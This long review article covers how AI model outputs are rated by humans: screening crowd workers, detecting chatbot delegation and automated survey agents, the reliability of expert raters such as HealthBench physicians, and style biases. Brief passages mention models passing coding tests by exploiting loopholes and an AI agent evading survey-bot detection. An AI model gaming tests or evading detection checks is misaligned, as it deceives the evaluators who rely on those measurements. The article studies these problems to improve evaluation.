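TechCrunch reported in *Google's Gemini is forcing contractors to rate AI responses outside their expertise* (2024) that raters at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic could no longer skip prompts that required specialist knowledge. They now had to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the relevant knowledge. Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings help measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its algorithms.

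A rater without medical training can judge whether a medical answer is well organized, but including the same person's accuracy score distorts the average. Evaluators can prevent this by adding a "cannot judge" option to each criterion and leaving those ratings out of the accuracy score. They should also set time limits only after timing careful raters in a pilot study, and pay raters for the time they spend fact-checking.

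### Screening, step by step

A qualification task before the main study tests whether candidates understand the instructions. Many evaluators rely instead on a worker's approval rate, the share of past tasks that clients accepted. Filtering by approval rate excludes few people because clients rarely reject work. Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of MTurk workers have an approval rate of at least 98%.

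In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) tested a more demanding procedure on 200 MTurk workers who already had approval rates of at least 99%. Candidates studied definitions and examples of six qualities of a summary, restated the instructions in their own words, and judged three summaries. The researchers compared these judgments with their own. Candidates who made at most one mistake could go on to an endurance task, in which they rated ten batches of four summaries.

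| Stage | Workers left |
|---|---|
| Started the qualification task | 200 |
| Passed its attention check | 138 |
| Made at most one mistake | 26 |
| Finished the endurance task | 12 |
| Finished a further 30 batches within a week | 8 |

Finding the 12 workers cost $514, or about $43 each. The 174 candidates who did not qualify earned $1 each, which the researchers put at $2 an hour. Evaluators who plan to reject most candidates should budget to pay them properly.

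In the final task, workers scored how much information two summaries shared. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.53 among the eight screened workers and 0.08 among 276 unscreened workers. But the researchers could not show that the screened workers were right. On 50 questions that experts also answered, the correlation between the workers' scores and the experts' was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65, which is too wide to tell whether the workers matched the experts fairly well or not at all. GPT-4's correlation with the experts was 0.83, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.96.

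These workers had passed a test with known answers, but it covered only three summaries and used a different task from the final one. High agreement afterwards could not make up for this. A qualification task should therefore use the same kind of question as the main study, with answers the evaluators have verified.

Evaluators can continue this test during the main study by mixing in items with known answers. In its pilot, *The Next Chapter* included one story by a person and one by a crude program that chose each word from the two before it. The researchers' colleagues scored them 4.5 and 1.4 on average. Workers qualified if they gave the human story at least 3.5 and the program's story no more than 2. The difference between the stories is obvious enough to catch people who aren't reading, but not people who miss subtle errors. In the school's history study, the known items should include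 answers with one plausible mistake, such as the claim that Michael Collins landed on the Moon. They should not include matters of taste, because raters would then fail for disagreeing with the evaluators.

An attention check is an instruction placed within the task, such as "choose 2 for this answer", that anyone who reads the text will notice. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) included one in every task and discarded the responses that failed. Passing shows only that a person or a program processed the text. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, reported that an automated survey respondent passed 99.8% of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials.

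Response times can reveal raters who could not have read the text. Zhang, Mille and colleagues estimated reading times at 130 words per minute and found that one of their 12 qualified workers had often submitted ratings sooner than that. Without this person, agreement in the endurance task rose from 0.40 to 0.45. But 130 words per minute is slow for silent reading, so a strict cutoff at that speed would also exclude some quick, careful readers. Time filters also don't always help. When the researchers kept only the unscreened workers who had taken long enough and finished at least three batches, 25 people remained and agreement hardly changed.

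Repeated items show whether raters agree with themselves. In a pairwise comparison, evaluators can show a pair again later with the answers swapped. A rater who always clicks on the left will contradict the earlier choice every time. A rater who clicks at random will match the earlier choice half the time, so a few repeats are not enough to detect random clicking reliably. With five repeated pairs, a random clicker has a 19% chance of matching on at least four. With ten pairs and a pass mark of eight, the chance is about 5%. The pass mark should allow for honest changes of mind.

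Checking each rater's self-consistency can also help evaluators keep careful raters who disagree with the majority. In *ARTICLE*, Dutta, Pandita and colleagues (2025) studied ratings of how offensive comments were, where removing outliers can exclude a minority view. They showed a language model ten of a person's ratings, had it predict the rest, and removed people whose ratings it predicted poorly. One removed rater had marked "Can't wait to see you guys" as offensive and an obscene comment as harmless. However, the method may also remove people whose judgments depend on context that the model misses.

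All of these checks need thresholds, and evaluators should set them before they see which model scores higher. In Karpinska and colleagues' study, removing fast workers raised one day's average coherence score for the human stories from 3.92 to 4.33. That increase is four times the original gap between those stories and GPT-2's. Zhang, Mille and colleagues also tried a statistical filter that estimates each worker's competence from the ratings. Raising the filter's threshold increased agreement from 0.38 to 0.75 but left ratings for only 18 of the 30 batches, with an average of 1.2 workers each.

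The written rules should state what counts as a failure, whether a failure removes one rating or all of that person's ratings, and how the evaluators will replace the removed ratings. Readers also need to know how many people failed and whether including their ratings changes the result. Clark and colleagues, for example, reported rejecting 445 participants, or 18.6%, for reasons such as copied or uninterpretable explanations.

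### When raters let a language model answer

A rater can paste two answers into a chatbot and submit its choice. The evaluators then record the chatbot's judgment as a person's, though they had no say in which chatbot the rater used. If they use these ratings to test an automated judge, they may be comparing one language model with another.

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) made an early estimate of how often crowd workers use language models. They paid 44 MTurk workers $1 per summary to shorten medical abstracts, and trained a classifier to distinguish summaries people wrote before ChatGPT existed from summaries ChatGPT wrote for the same task. The classifier attributed 33% to 46% of the 46 new summaries to a language model, depending on the confidence threshold. Keystroke records supported the result: at the stricter threshold,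 the classifier labeled all five summaries typed without pasting as human. However, the sample was small, and workers have more reason to use a chatbot when they must write text than when they only click on a score.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) then tested ways to prevent this in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, giving a similar task to 720 people on Prolific. Estimated use was 28% without restrictions and 16% when they directly asked people not to use language models and either blocked copying and pasting or showed the abstract as an image. Asking people afterwards whether they had used one was unreliable, because only 11 of the 31 people with the clearest signs of use admitted it. Prevention also had drawbacks, because blocking pasting removed a useful clue for detection, and people directly asked not to use language models kept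 fewer of the abstract's key terms.

Newer estimates of language model use among crowd workers vary with the platform and with what researchers count as evidence. Xu and Malkin recorded typing and pasting in a summer 2025 survey about drones and privacy, and suspected language model use in fewer than 10% of responses on Prolific and more than 80% on MTurk. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports about 9% for 928 Prolific participants, after researchers compared each flagged person's keystrokes with the submitted text. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something. That figure is an upper limit, since people copy and paste for other reasons too.

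In the study of 928 participants, those who appeared to get answers from AI or another outside source scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others. Many of them would therefore pass a screening test made of items with known answers, and such a test might even favor them over honest raters.

Software that completes whole tasks without a person is a separate problem. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that even if an automated respondent can complete one survey, it may not be able to keep an account on a platform that checks identities and monitors behavior over time. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another has advised it, but the distinction is sound. Two later studies measured how often such software turns up.

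Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on several AI agents and on 211 people who took a survey in person. They kept the five that caught many agents and few people. On seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one of the five ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk, compared with 2.4% of the people tested in person. Unusual typing was the most effective sign of an agent. One agent, whose designer knew the tests, escaped detection, but it cost $6.23 per survey to run, while participants earned $1. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

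*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports lower rates of AI agents among its 5,200 respondents, 11% to 16% on MTurk and at most 1% elsewhere. Differences between platforms in the quality of human responses mattered several times more. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded this study and has not let outside researchers examine its detection tool, which Westwood criticized. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues also found the fewest failures on Prolific and the most on MTurk, so the ranking of the platforms does not depend on that tool alone. Their figures are higher, perhaps partly because their tests could also flag people who pasted text.

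These studies looked at surveys and writing tasks, so their percentages may not apply to people who compare model answers. The rate matters because delegating comparisons to a chatbot can change which model wins. Suppose people prefer model A to model B in 54% of comparisons, while the chatbot picks A in 30%. If raters delegate 6% of the comparisons, A's recorded share is 0.94 × 54% + 0.06 × 30%, or about 53%. If they delegate 41%, it falls to 44% and B wins. Recruiting more raters from the same source would not correct this, because the chatbot would bias their answers in the same direction.

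Clicks alone give little evidence of who made a choice. Evaluators can ask for a short typed reason on some items and, with raters' consent, record typing and pasting. They can also have a small group rate the same items under supervision, without access to a chatbot. If this group prefers a different model, evaluators should find out why before publishing the online raters' results.

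## What makes expert raters reliable

Good expert ratings require knowledge of the subject and a consistent way of turning that knowledge into scores. Professional training mostly develops the knowledge, so hiring professionals solves the most obvious problem with crowd workers, who may not know whether an answer is right. But a cardiologist who knows a great deal about chest pain may still score the same answer 5 on Monday and 3 on Friday, or disagree with a colleague about what counts as a "complete" answer.

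Experts can disagree with their own earlier judgments. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. When a biopsy showed atypia (cells that look abnormal but are not clearly cancerous), they repeated their first diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### Conditions for trusting expert judgment

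Psychologists long disagreed about how good experts are. *Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) traced the dispute to the kinds of experts each side had studied. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behavior, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had studied experts in stable fields, such as physics. Experts tend to do well when their tasks are repetitive and predictable, when they can break a problem into parts, and when they find out whether they were right.

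Drawing on Shanteau and on a 2009 article by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, Larrick and Feiler conclude in *Expertise in Decision Making* that people learn from experience only if it gives them immediate, accurate feedback, which is possible only if the task is predictable. Weather forecasters have a predictable task and learn the next day whether it rained. *Context Matters in Expert Performance* points out that emergency physicians, by contrast, get relatively little feedback about outcomes.

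Physicians who rate model answers usually get no feedback on whether their ratings were right. If they mark an answer as safe, they never learn what happened to a patient who followed it. Even physicians with years of practice may therefore not have learned to rate answers well.

How far to trust an expert also depends on the criterion. Accountants constantly check whether the totals in a profit-and-loss statement add up, and someone soon notices if a total is wrong. They have much less practice and feedback in judging which of two layouts a client would prefer.

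### Measuring discrimination and inconsistency

Evaluators can test a rater's consistency without knowing the right answers. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio, named after the statistician William Cochran and the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau, compares how well a rater separates different answers with how much the rater's scores for the same answer vary:

ratio = discrimination / inconsistency

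To calculate discrimination, evaluators average the rater's scores for each answer, take the variance of those averages, and multiply it by the number of times the rater scored each answer. To calculate inconsistency, they take the variance of the rater's repeated scores for each answer and average those variances over all the answers.

Suppose that three physicians each score four answers twice on a 7-point scale.

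| Physician | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2 | 2, 4 | 5, 5 | 6, 6 | 6.67 | 0.50 | 13.3 |
| B | 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 4, 6 | 5, 7 | 6.67 | 2.00 | 3.3 |
| C | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 6 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1.0 |

Physician A scores four answers twice each, and the average scores are 2, 3, 5 and 6. The variance of these averages is 3.33, which is doubled to 6.67 because each answer has two scores. Only the second answer received two different scores. Their variance is 2, so the average variance across the four answers is 0.5, and the ratio of 6.67 to 0.5 is 13.3. Physician B has the same averages but changes every score by two points the second time, which raises the average variance to 2 and lowers the ratio to 3.3.

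Physician C gave almost every answer a 5, so the scores hardly distinguish good answers from bad ones. C would still look excellent on an ordinary consistency check, having repeated the same score for three of the four answers. Random scores should produce a ratio of about 1.

A high ratio does not show that a rater's scores are correct, since a physician who consistently rewarded length would also have a high ratio. The ratio also depends on the answers, because excellent and terrible answers are easier to tell apart than several decent ones, so evaluators should compare raters only on the same set of answers. Evaluators also have to plan ahead, because calculating the ratio requires raters to score some answers more than once.

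### When professionals changed the ranking

Translation provides some of the clearest evidence that raters' expertise can change a result. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) re-evaluated entries from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual machine translation competition, using ten versions of each text, including two or three by human translators. For each language pair, six professional translators marked errors using MQM, the scheme described earlier. A separate group of six rated the translations from 0 to 6, as did crowd workers.

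The table gives the human translations' places among the ten versions. The competition itself had ranked only nine of the Chinese–English versions.

| Human translation | Competition's ranking | Crowd workers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, marked errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English–German, second | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| English–German, paraphrased | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
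| Chinese–English, first | not ranked | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese–English, second | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Both groups of professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. Crowd workers ranked a machine system first for Chinese–English and one of the human translations seventh. They also ranked four versions above the paraphrased German translation, an existing translation that linguists had reworded as much as possible. Freitag and colleagues think crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the original.

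Crowd workers and professionals used the same scale, so the difference between their rankings comes mainly from who was rating. The comparison is imperfect because each passage had three professional ratings but only one crowd rating. For English–German, the professionals also separated the versions much more clearly, with average scores from 3.32 to 5.16, compared with 4.85 to 5.31 for the crowd workers. The rating format mattered less. Professionals who gave a single score and professionals who marked errors ranked the systems in nearly the same order, although they often disagreed about individual passages.

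The professionals still differed from one another. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement of about 0.58 for English–German and 0.41 for Chinese–English between pairs of translators marking errors, and lower agreement with simpler rating methods. Translators also differed in severity. In Chinese–English, the most lenient gave an average penalty of 3.50 points and the most severe gave 6.27. That gap is more than three times the gap between the best and worst machine systems, which had average penalties of 5.03 and 5.85.

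Differences in severity between translators did little harm to the ranking because each translator scored all ten versions of every assigned document, so a severe translator lowered every system's score. If Freitag and colleagues had given different systems to different translators, these differences could easily have determined the ranking.

The study supports using professionals when differences in quality are subtle, but translation is a favorable case because translators can check the output against the original text and point to what is missing or wrong. Physicians who judge open-ended medical advice often have no such reference text.

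### HealthBench and its physicians

OpenAI's HealthBench relies on physicians to write criteria and check its automated grading. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a similar test for Chinese medicine, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Language models generated most of the conversations.

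*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), which adapts part of HealthBench for Japan, explains how HealthBench is scored. Each criterion carries points, up to 10 for desirable content and down to −10 for errors and safety risks. A grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available. HealthBench then averages the scores across conversations.

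For example, suppose a question about chest pain has three criteria. An answer earns 9 points for advising the user to call an ambulance and 5 for asking when the pain began. It loses 6 for recommending a drug without a warning about allergies. An answer that gives the ambulance advice, asks nothing and recommends the drug without a warning scores (9 − 6) / 14, or 21%. If another physician accepts a vague remark about side effects as an adequate warning, the same answer scores 9 / 14, or 64%. A single disagreement matters less when a question has more criteria, but it can still matter if the disputed criterion carries many points.

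OpenAI also had physicians grade a sample of answers on 34 widely applicable criteria, and released the results. Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed these 60,896 yes/no judgments by 186 physicians. The judgments covered 29,511 cases, each consisting of one criterion applied to one answer, and nearly all cases had exactly two graders. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, which is only modestly better than chance. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two physicians assigning labels at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases.

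The researchers then divided the variation in the yes/no labels among its possible sources. The physician's identity accounted for only 2.4%, so few physicians were much stricter or more lenient than the rest. Dropping the votes of the seven physicians whose grading stood out most lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. The criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variation, because answers meet some criteria more often than others.

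The remaining 81.8% came from the particular case and from unexplained variation in judgment. Some of this reflects real differences in whether answers meet a criterion, rather than disagreement between physicians. Still, it suggests that removing a few "bad" physicians would not resolve the disagreement. Two physicians with the same general standards can still disagree about whether a specific sentence counts as an adequate warning.

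Missing information was one of the few things that predicted disagreement. In a separate process, physicians had labeled some conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with disagreement | Odds of disagreement, compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% | 2.55 |

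The 2.55 figure covers missing context and ambiguous phrasing together. For a separate label covering insufficient context alone, the odds increased less, by a factor of 1.56. For genuine medical uncertainty, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.82 to 1.25, so the data show no effect but do not rule out a modest one.

Physicians did not disagree more where medicine has no settled answer, possibly because they can agree that a response should state the uncertainty. But when a conversation leaves out the patient's age or medication, physicians may make different assumptions about them. This fits the finding by Malaviya and colleagues that raters agree more when they know what the user needs.

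However, conversations with missing information may also differ in other ways, including the criteria physicians applied to them. The uncertainty labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Adding context is worthwhile, but these results give no reason to expect it to remove most disagreement.

Borgohain and Mariathas also tested whether physicians graded better in their own specialty. They found no advantage, but the test was too weak to rule one out. The data do not record specialties, so the researchers used a language model to sort the conversations by subject, then guessed each physician's specialty from the other cases that physician had graded. On average, only 42% of a physician's cases fell in their most common specialty.

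### How other groups of experts compare

Agreement is far from perfect in other studies with well-qualified raters. Each study uses a different measure, so the figures in this table cannot be used to rank the groups.

| Study | Raters | Task | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Physicians, usually two per case | Is the criterion met? | Unanimous in 77.5% of cases |
| JHealthBench-L | Two Japanese physicians per answer | Is the criterion met? | Same label for 75.6% of items |
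| ClinConsensus | 90 mostly junior and 45 mostly senior physicians | Is the criterion met? | 0.71 to 0.84, depending on the model |
| GDPval | Specialists in each occupation | Which work is better? | 71%, counting a tie against a preference as half |

Zheng and colleagues give the most information about seniority. Their first group had 80 residents (doctors still in specialist training) and 10 attending physicians (doctors who have completed it). Everyone in the second group was an attending physician or more senior. Both groups judged the answers of 11 models to the same 250 cases, using 30 yes/no criteria per case. The researchers treated one group's 82,500 decisions as predictions of the other's and calculated macro-F1, which gives equal weight to criteria met and criteria missed and equals 1 when the groups agree completely.

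The average was 0.77, so the mostly junior group and the senior group made broadly similar decisions. A hospital could reasonably conclude that residents are good enough for this kind of checking if it already has detailed criteria for what to look for, but the study does not test whether residents could write those criteria. It also can't show which group was right when they disagreed.

Agreement varied more with the model, and was highest for DeepSeek V3.2 and lowest for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The difficult answers were often plausible but left important points implicit, such as when to seek emergency help or who should not take a drug. One physician may consider an implied warning sufficient while another wants it stated explicitly. The criteria need a rule for whether implied warnings count, just as the history teacher needed a rule for time zones.

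In Hisada and colleagues' study, two physicians who had not edited a case each graded a model's answer to it, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.51. The team also found faulty criteria in HealthBench. One deducted 8 points for appropriate first-aid instructions. In another case, one criterion awarded 7 points for stopping a medication and a second deducted 10 for stopping the same medication. These mistakes, along with duplicates and cut-off sentences, made up more than a third of the problems the team corrected during quality control. A careful physician who follows a faulty criterion will produce a consistent but wrong score.

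The professionals who wrote GDPval's tasks had an average of 14 years' experience and had passed an interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Patwardhan and colleagues recruited additional specialists to do the grading but do not describe their selection in the same detail. Graders spent an average of 109 minutes the first time they judged work on a given task, and they wrote detailed reasons for their choices.

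The expert raters agreed only 71% of the time, on a measure where people who chose at random and never declared a tie would reach 50%. Other specialists later reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost to a human professional. In 23% of these reviews, they thought GPT-5's work was better. Their most common verdict was that it was acceptable but not as good. In about 3%, they judged it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, which a count of wins and losses would not show.

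GDPval's specialists agreed more about weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. But in ClinConsensus, GPT-5.2 scored highest and also had one of the highest levels of agreement, so better models do not always produce more disagreement. Agreement depends on how many of a model's answers are close to the threshold raters apply, whether that is parity with a human or a sufficiently explicit warning.

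### Why experts' stated criteria may not be enough

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, found signs that asking experts how they decide and turning their answers into a rubric may not make their ratings more consistent. Nine experts in language technology and IT scored patent-based business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size. The researchers later asked them about their background, their criteria and their reasoning on a few examples.

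They then adjusted a small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to imitate each expert. Given only the expert's background, the model matched the expert's score exactly in 20% to 39% of cases. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered this rate for seven of the nine experts, by as much as 13 percentage points, and raised it for only one. Adding explanations of example scores did not solve the problem.

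Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on tacit knowledge, which they can't put into words. The experts also described their criteria after scoring, so they may have been rationalizing. But the evidence is indirect. A small model may be bad at using long descriptions, and a person who read the same criteria might have predicted the scores better.

Evaluators can check whether written criteria capture expert judgment by having one group of experts write the criteria and score a set of answers. A second group then applies the criteria to the same answers without seeing the first group's scores. Large differences between the two sets of scores would show that the criteria leave something out. The evaluators can then ask the first group about specific answers instead of general principles. For example, an investor who claims to value originality but gives a highly original proposal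 a 2 may explain that no customer would pay for it.

### Practices that may help

Exam boards also need many teachers to mark the same essay question consistently, and several of their practices suit expert ratings. They give markers anchor examples, which are sample answers with agreed scores, and hold calibration rounds in which markers score the same work and discuss their differences. Two markers score some of the essays, and a senior examiner settles disputes. Researchers have used versions of these practices on model answers, but that doesn't show that the practices help.

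The evidence from model output is better for choosing suitable raters. When Freitag and colleagues had professionals and non-professionals rate on the same scale, the two groups ranked the systems differently. Whether raters also need to match the specialty within a profession remains unclear, because HealthBench tested this only weakly. Matching them is still sensible when an answer depends on specialist facts, such as the dose of a rarely used drug.

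Raters and criteria also have to fit the users' country. In one HealthBench conversation about chest pain, the translated criterion required Brazilian emergency numbers. According to an automated grader, none of 54 model answers written for Japanese users met it. After Hisada and colleagues changed the criterion to use Japan's emergency number (119), 48 of the same answers met it.

Anchor examples work best near the boundaries between scores. Evaluators can show physicians two similar answers, one with a warning that just meets the criterion and one with a warning that just misses it, and explain the difference. This is more useful than showing an excellent answer and a dangerous one, because physicians would agree about those anyway. Evaluators should not reuse the anchor examples in the main study.

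In a calibration round, experts score the same answers and discuss their differences, as the two history teachers did in the trial described earlier. They should score the first 10 or 20 answers alone, since an early remark by a senior colleague can influence everyone else. After the discussion, they score fresh answers to see whether any new rules still work.

Zheng and colleagues report that the 100 physicians who wrote most of the ClinConsensus cases received guideline training and completed a pilot round, and that colleagues in the same specialty then reviewed their work. The researchers did not vary these steps, so their results cannot show which ones helped. Clark and colleagues tested brief training and found that it helped only a little, but their raters were crowd workers trying to recognize machine-written text.

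How much a calibration round helps depends on why raters disagree. Physicians' overall strictness explained little of the variation in HealthBench's yes/no labels, so a session that only made strict physicians more lenient would barely help. The translators who marked errors differed much more in how severely they judged them, so a session on what counts as a major error might help more.

Experts also need enough time and the right tools. A programmer who only reads a short script may miss that it crashes on an empty file, but running it on one would reveal the crash in seconds. A lawyer has to look up a cited judgment to know whether it exists. GDPval's long grading times suggest how long a careful check of a day's work may take, though Patwardhan and colleagues did not test whether shorter reviews would have changed the results. Evaluators can test whether raters have enough time by giving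 a few of them extra and seeing how many scores they revise.

When two physicians rate the same answer and only one marks a criterion as met, there is no majority to settle the score. The evaluators can bring in a third rater or use adjudication, in which someone examines the evidence and decides. The two raters can give their reasons in writing before the adjudicator sees either score. If the disagreement comes from an overlooked fact, the adjudicator corrects the score. If it comes from an unclear criterion, the evaluators clarify it and raters recheck every answer it affects. If both experts have good reasons, the evaluators can record the case as disputed.

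In the study by Hisada and colleagues, physicians among the authors settled disagreements over labels. This gives evaluators cleaner labels, but it does not show that independent experts would agree. Evaluators should therefore keep the original ratings and report the level of agreement before adjudication. Otherwise, readers may assume that the experts agreed without discussion.

The research on expertise most directly supports giving raters feedback, but the feedback needs a trustworthy source. If a lead rater corrects everyone else's scores, the others learn to imitate the lead rater, including any mistakes. Cases with known outcomes are a better source where they exist. Physicians can rate answers about old cases in which later tests established the diagnosis, and programmers can find out whether code they approved passed a hidden set of tests. For matters of taste or long-term usefulness,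 there may be no outcome to learn from.

### When models match or beat the experts

All of this assumes that experts can recognize a better answer than they would have written themselves, which is becoming less certain as models improve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluation organization METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. In coding tasks, evaluators can often run the programs to see which is faster, but they still need experts to choose tests that reflect real use and to notice when a program passes them by exploiting a loophole.

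Models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR had models design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that expert judgment is still valuable where answers can't be checked automatically. However, experts also judged the designs, and no later outcome was available to test their judgment.

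People can sometimes judge work that they could not have produced. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians at top-tier Chinese hospitals to answer 285 cases from the ClinConsensus benchmark. Other physicians graded these answers, which met an average of 10 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. The 11 models met between 40% and 52% across the full benchmark, even though a stricter automated grader scored them. The comparison is rough because a busy physician may give a short answer that suits a patient but covers few items on a long checklist. Still, a physician who would not have thought of all 30 points can usually tell whether an answer includes them.

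Rating is harder for experts when an answer contains something they do not know. They may reject a correct but unfamiliar treatment, or accept a false claim because the rest of the answer is good. Their ratings then measure how closely a model follows current professional opinion, and a model could lose points for a correct answer that goes beyond what the experts know. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that GDPval could eventually replace its human-made baseline with work from increasingly strong models. That would leave room for models to improve on the benchmark, but graders would still have to tell which of two excellent pieces of work was better.

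Evaluators can estimate how much their experts miss by planting errors in strong answers. They might change a dose, cite a withdrawn guideline or reverse a condition in a contract, then count how many the experts find in the time allowed. If physicians catch 9 of 10 planted dosing errors, there is some reason to trust their finding that a model made few such errors. If they catch only 3, the model may have made many more than they reported.

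## Errors that raters share

Adding raters does not remove a shared bias, as the length bonus in the first section showed. A shared bias can also make ratings look more reliable.

Suppose the true quality of a set of answers has a variance of 1, and each rater adds independent noise with a variance of 1. The correlation between two raters is their shared variance divided by the total variance, 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.50. Now suppose every rater also rewards confident wording, which is unrelated to quality and adds 1 to the shared variance. The correlation rises to 2 / (2 + 1), or about 0.67.

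| Correlation | No shared bias | Shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Between two raters | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Between one rater and true quality | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Between the average of very many raters and true quality | 1.00 | 0.71 |

An evaluator who looked only at agreement would choose the biased ratings. But if confident answers tended to be worse, a shared bias toward them would partly cancel real differences in quality, and agreement could fall.

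### Assertive answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether confident wording affects how many factual errors people notice. They had five language models summarize news, describe products and answer how-to questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to respond authoritatively, to respond cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or to use simple or complex language. Crowd workers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked the errors in 1,500 answers. The researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

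The table shows the share of answers marked as containing a factual error, leaving out refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowd workers reported errors in hesitant answers about three times as often as in assertive ones. The researchers reported errors in hesitant answers half as often as in assertive ones, perhaps because the hesitant answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Complex language had no significant effect on how many factual errors the crowd workers reported.

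The researchers' figures are less certain than they appear in the table. If they divided the 300 answers evenly, they checked about 60 per instruction, too few to be sure that the assertive answers really contained more errors than the hesitant ones. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large to be due to chance. The researchers also acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased, and the models date from 2023.

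Ordinary quality checks would not have caught the problem. In an earlier experiment in the same study, crowd workers recruited the same way were paying attention, since more than 97% of the time they gave a lower rating to an answer written for a different prompt. Their chance-corrected agreement about factual errors was 0.64, which Hosking and colleagues considered good. But the workers also marked these answers as less factual, although being off topic does not make a statement false. This looks like the halo effect described earlier.

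Separate groups rated the answers for overall quality and for assertiveness, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. Assertiveness may have raised the quality scores, or good answers may sound more assertive.

### Length and formatting

Raters also tend to prefer longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on comparisons people make during their own chatbot conversations. Answers 2,000 tokens (word fragments) shorter than their rivals won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. Hosking and colleagues found that quality ratings rose with length only until answers became repetitive.

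People on Scale AI's platform also favored answers with richer formatting and answers that took longer to load. The company suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but slow answers may also differ from fast ones in ways it did not measure. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public comparison site, suggests instead that slow answers may put users off. Evaluators who don't want speed to affect ratings can wait until both answers are complete before showing either.

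### Correcting for style

Evaluators can estimate how much style affects votes and adjust the ranking. The best-known method is style control, which the research group LMSYS added to its public voting site, Chatbot Arena, in August 2024. It extends the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a score, β, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores:

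P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

The odds of a win are P / (1 − P), so taking their logarithm gives a simple sum:

log odds = β_A − β_B

Style control adds a term for each visible difference between the two answers:

log odds = β_A − β_B + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × headers + γ₃ × bold text + γ₄ × lists

*Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) expresses each style difference between two answers as a proportion, (A − B) / (A + B), then rescales it so that the coefficients are comparable. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 20/1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20/60, or 0.33. A logistic regression then finds the model strengths (β) and style effects (γ) that best fit all the votes. It can separate the two because a model's answers vary in length and each model faces many opponents. If longer answers tend to win regardless of which model wrote them, the length coefficient,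 γ₁, rises and wordy models lose the part of their score that length explains.

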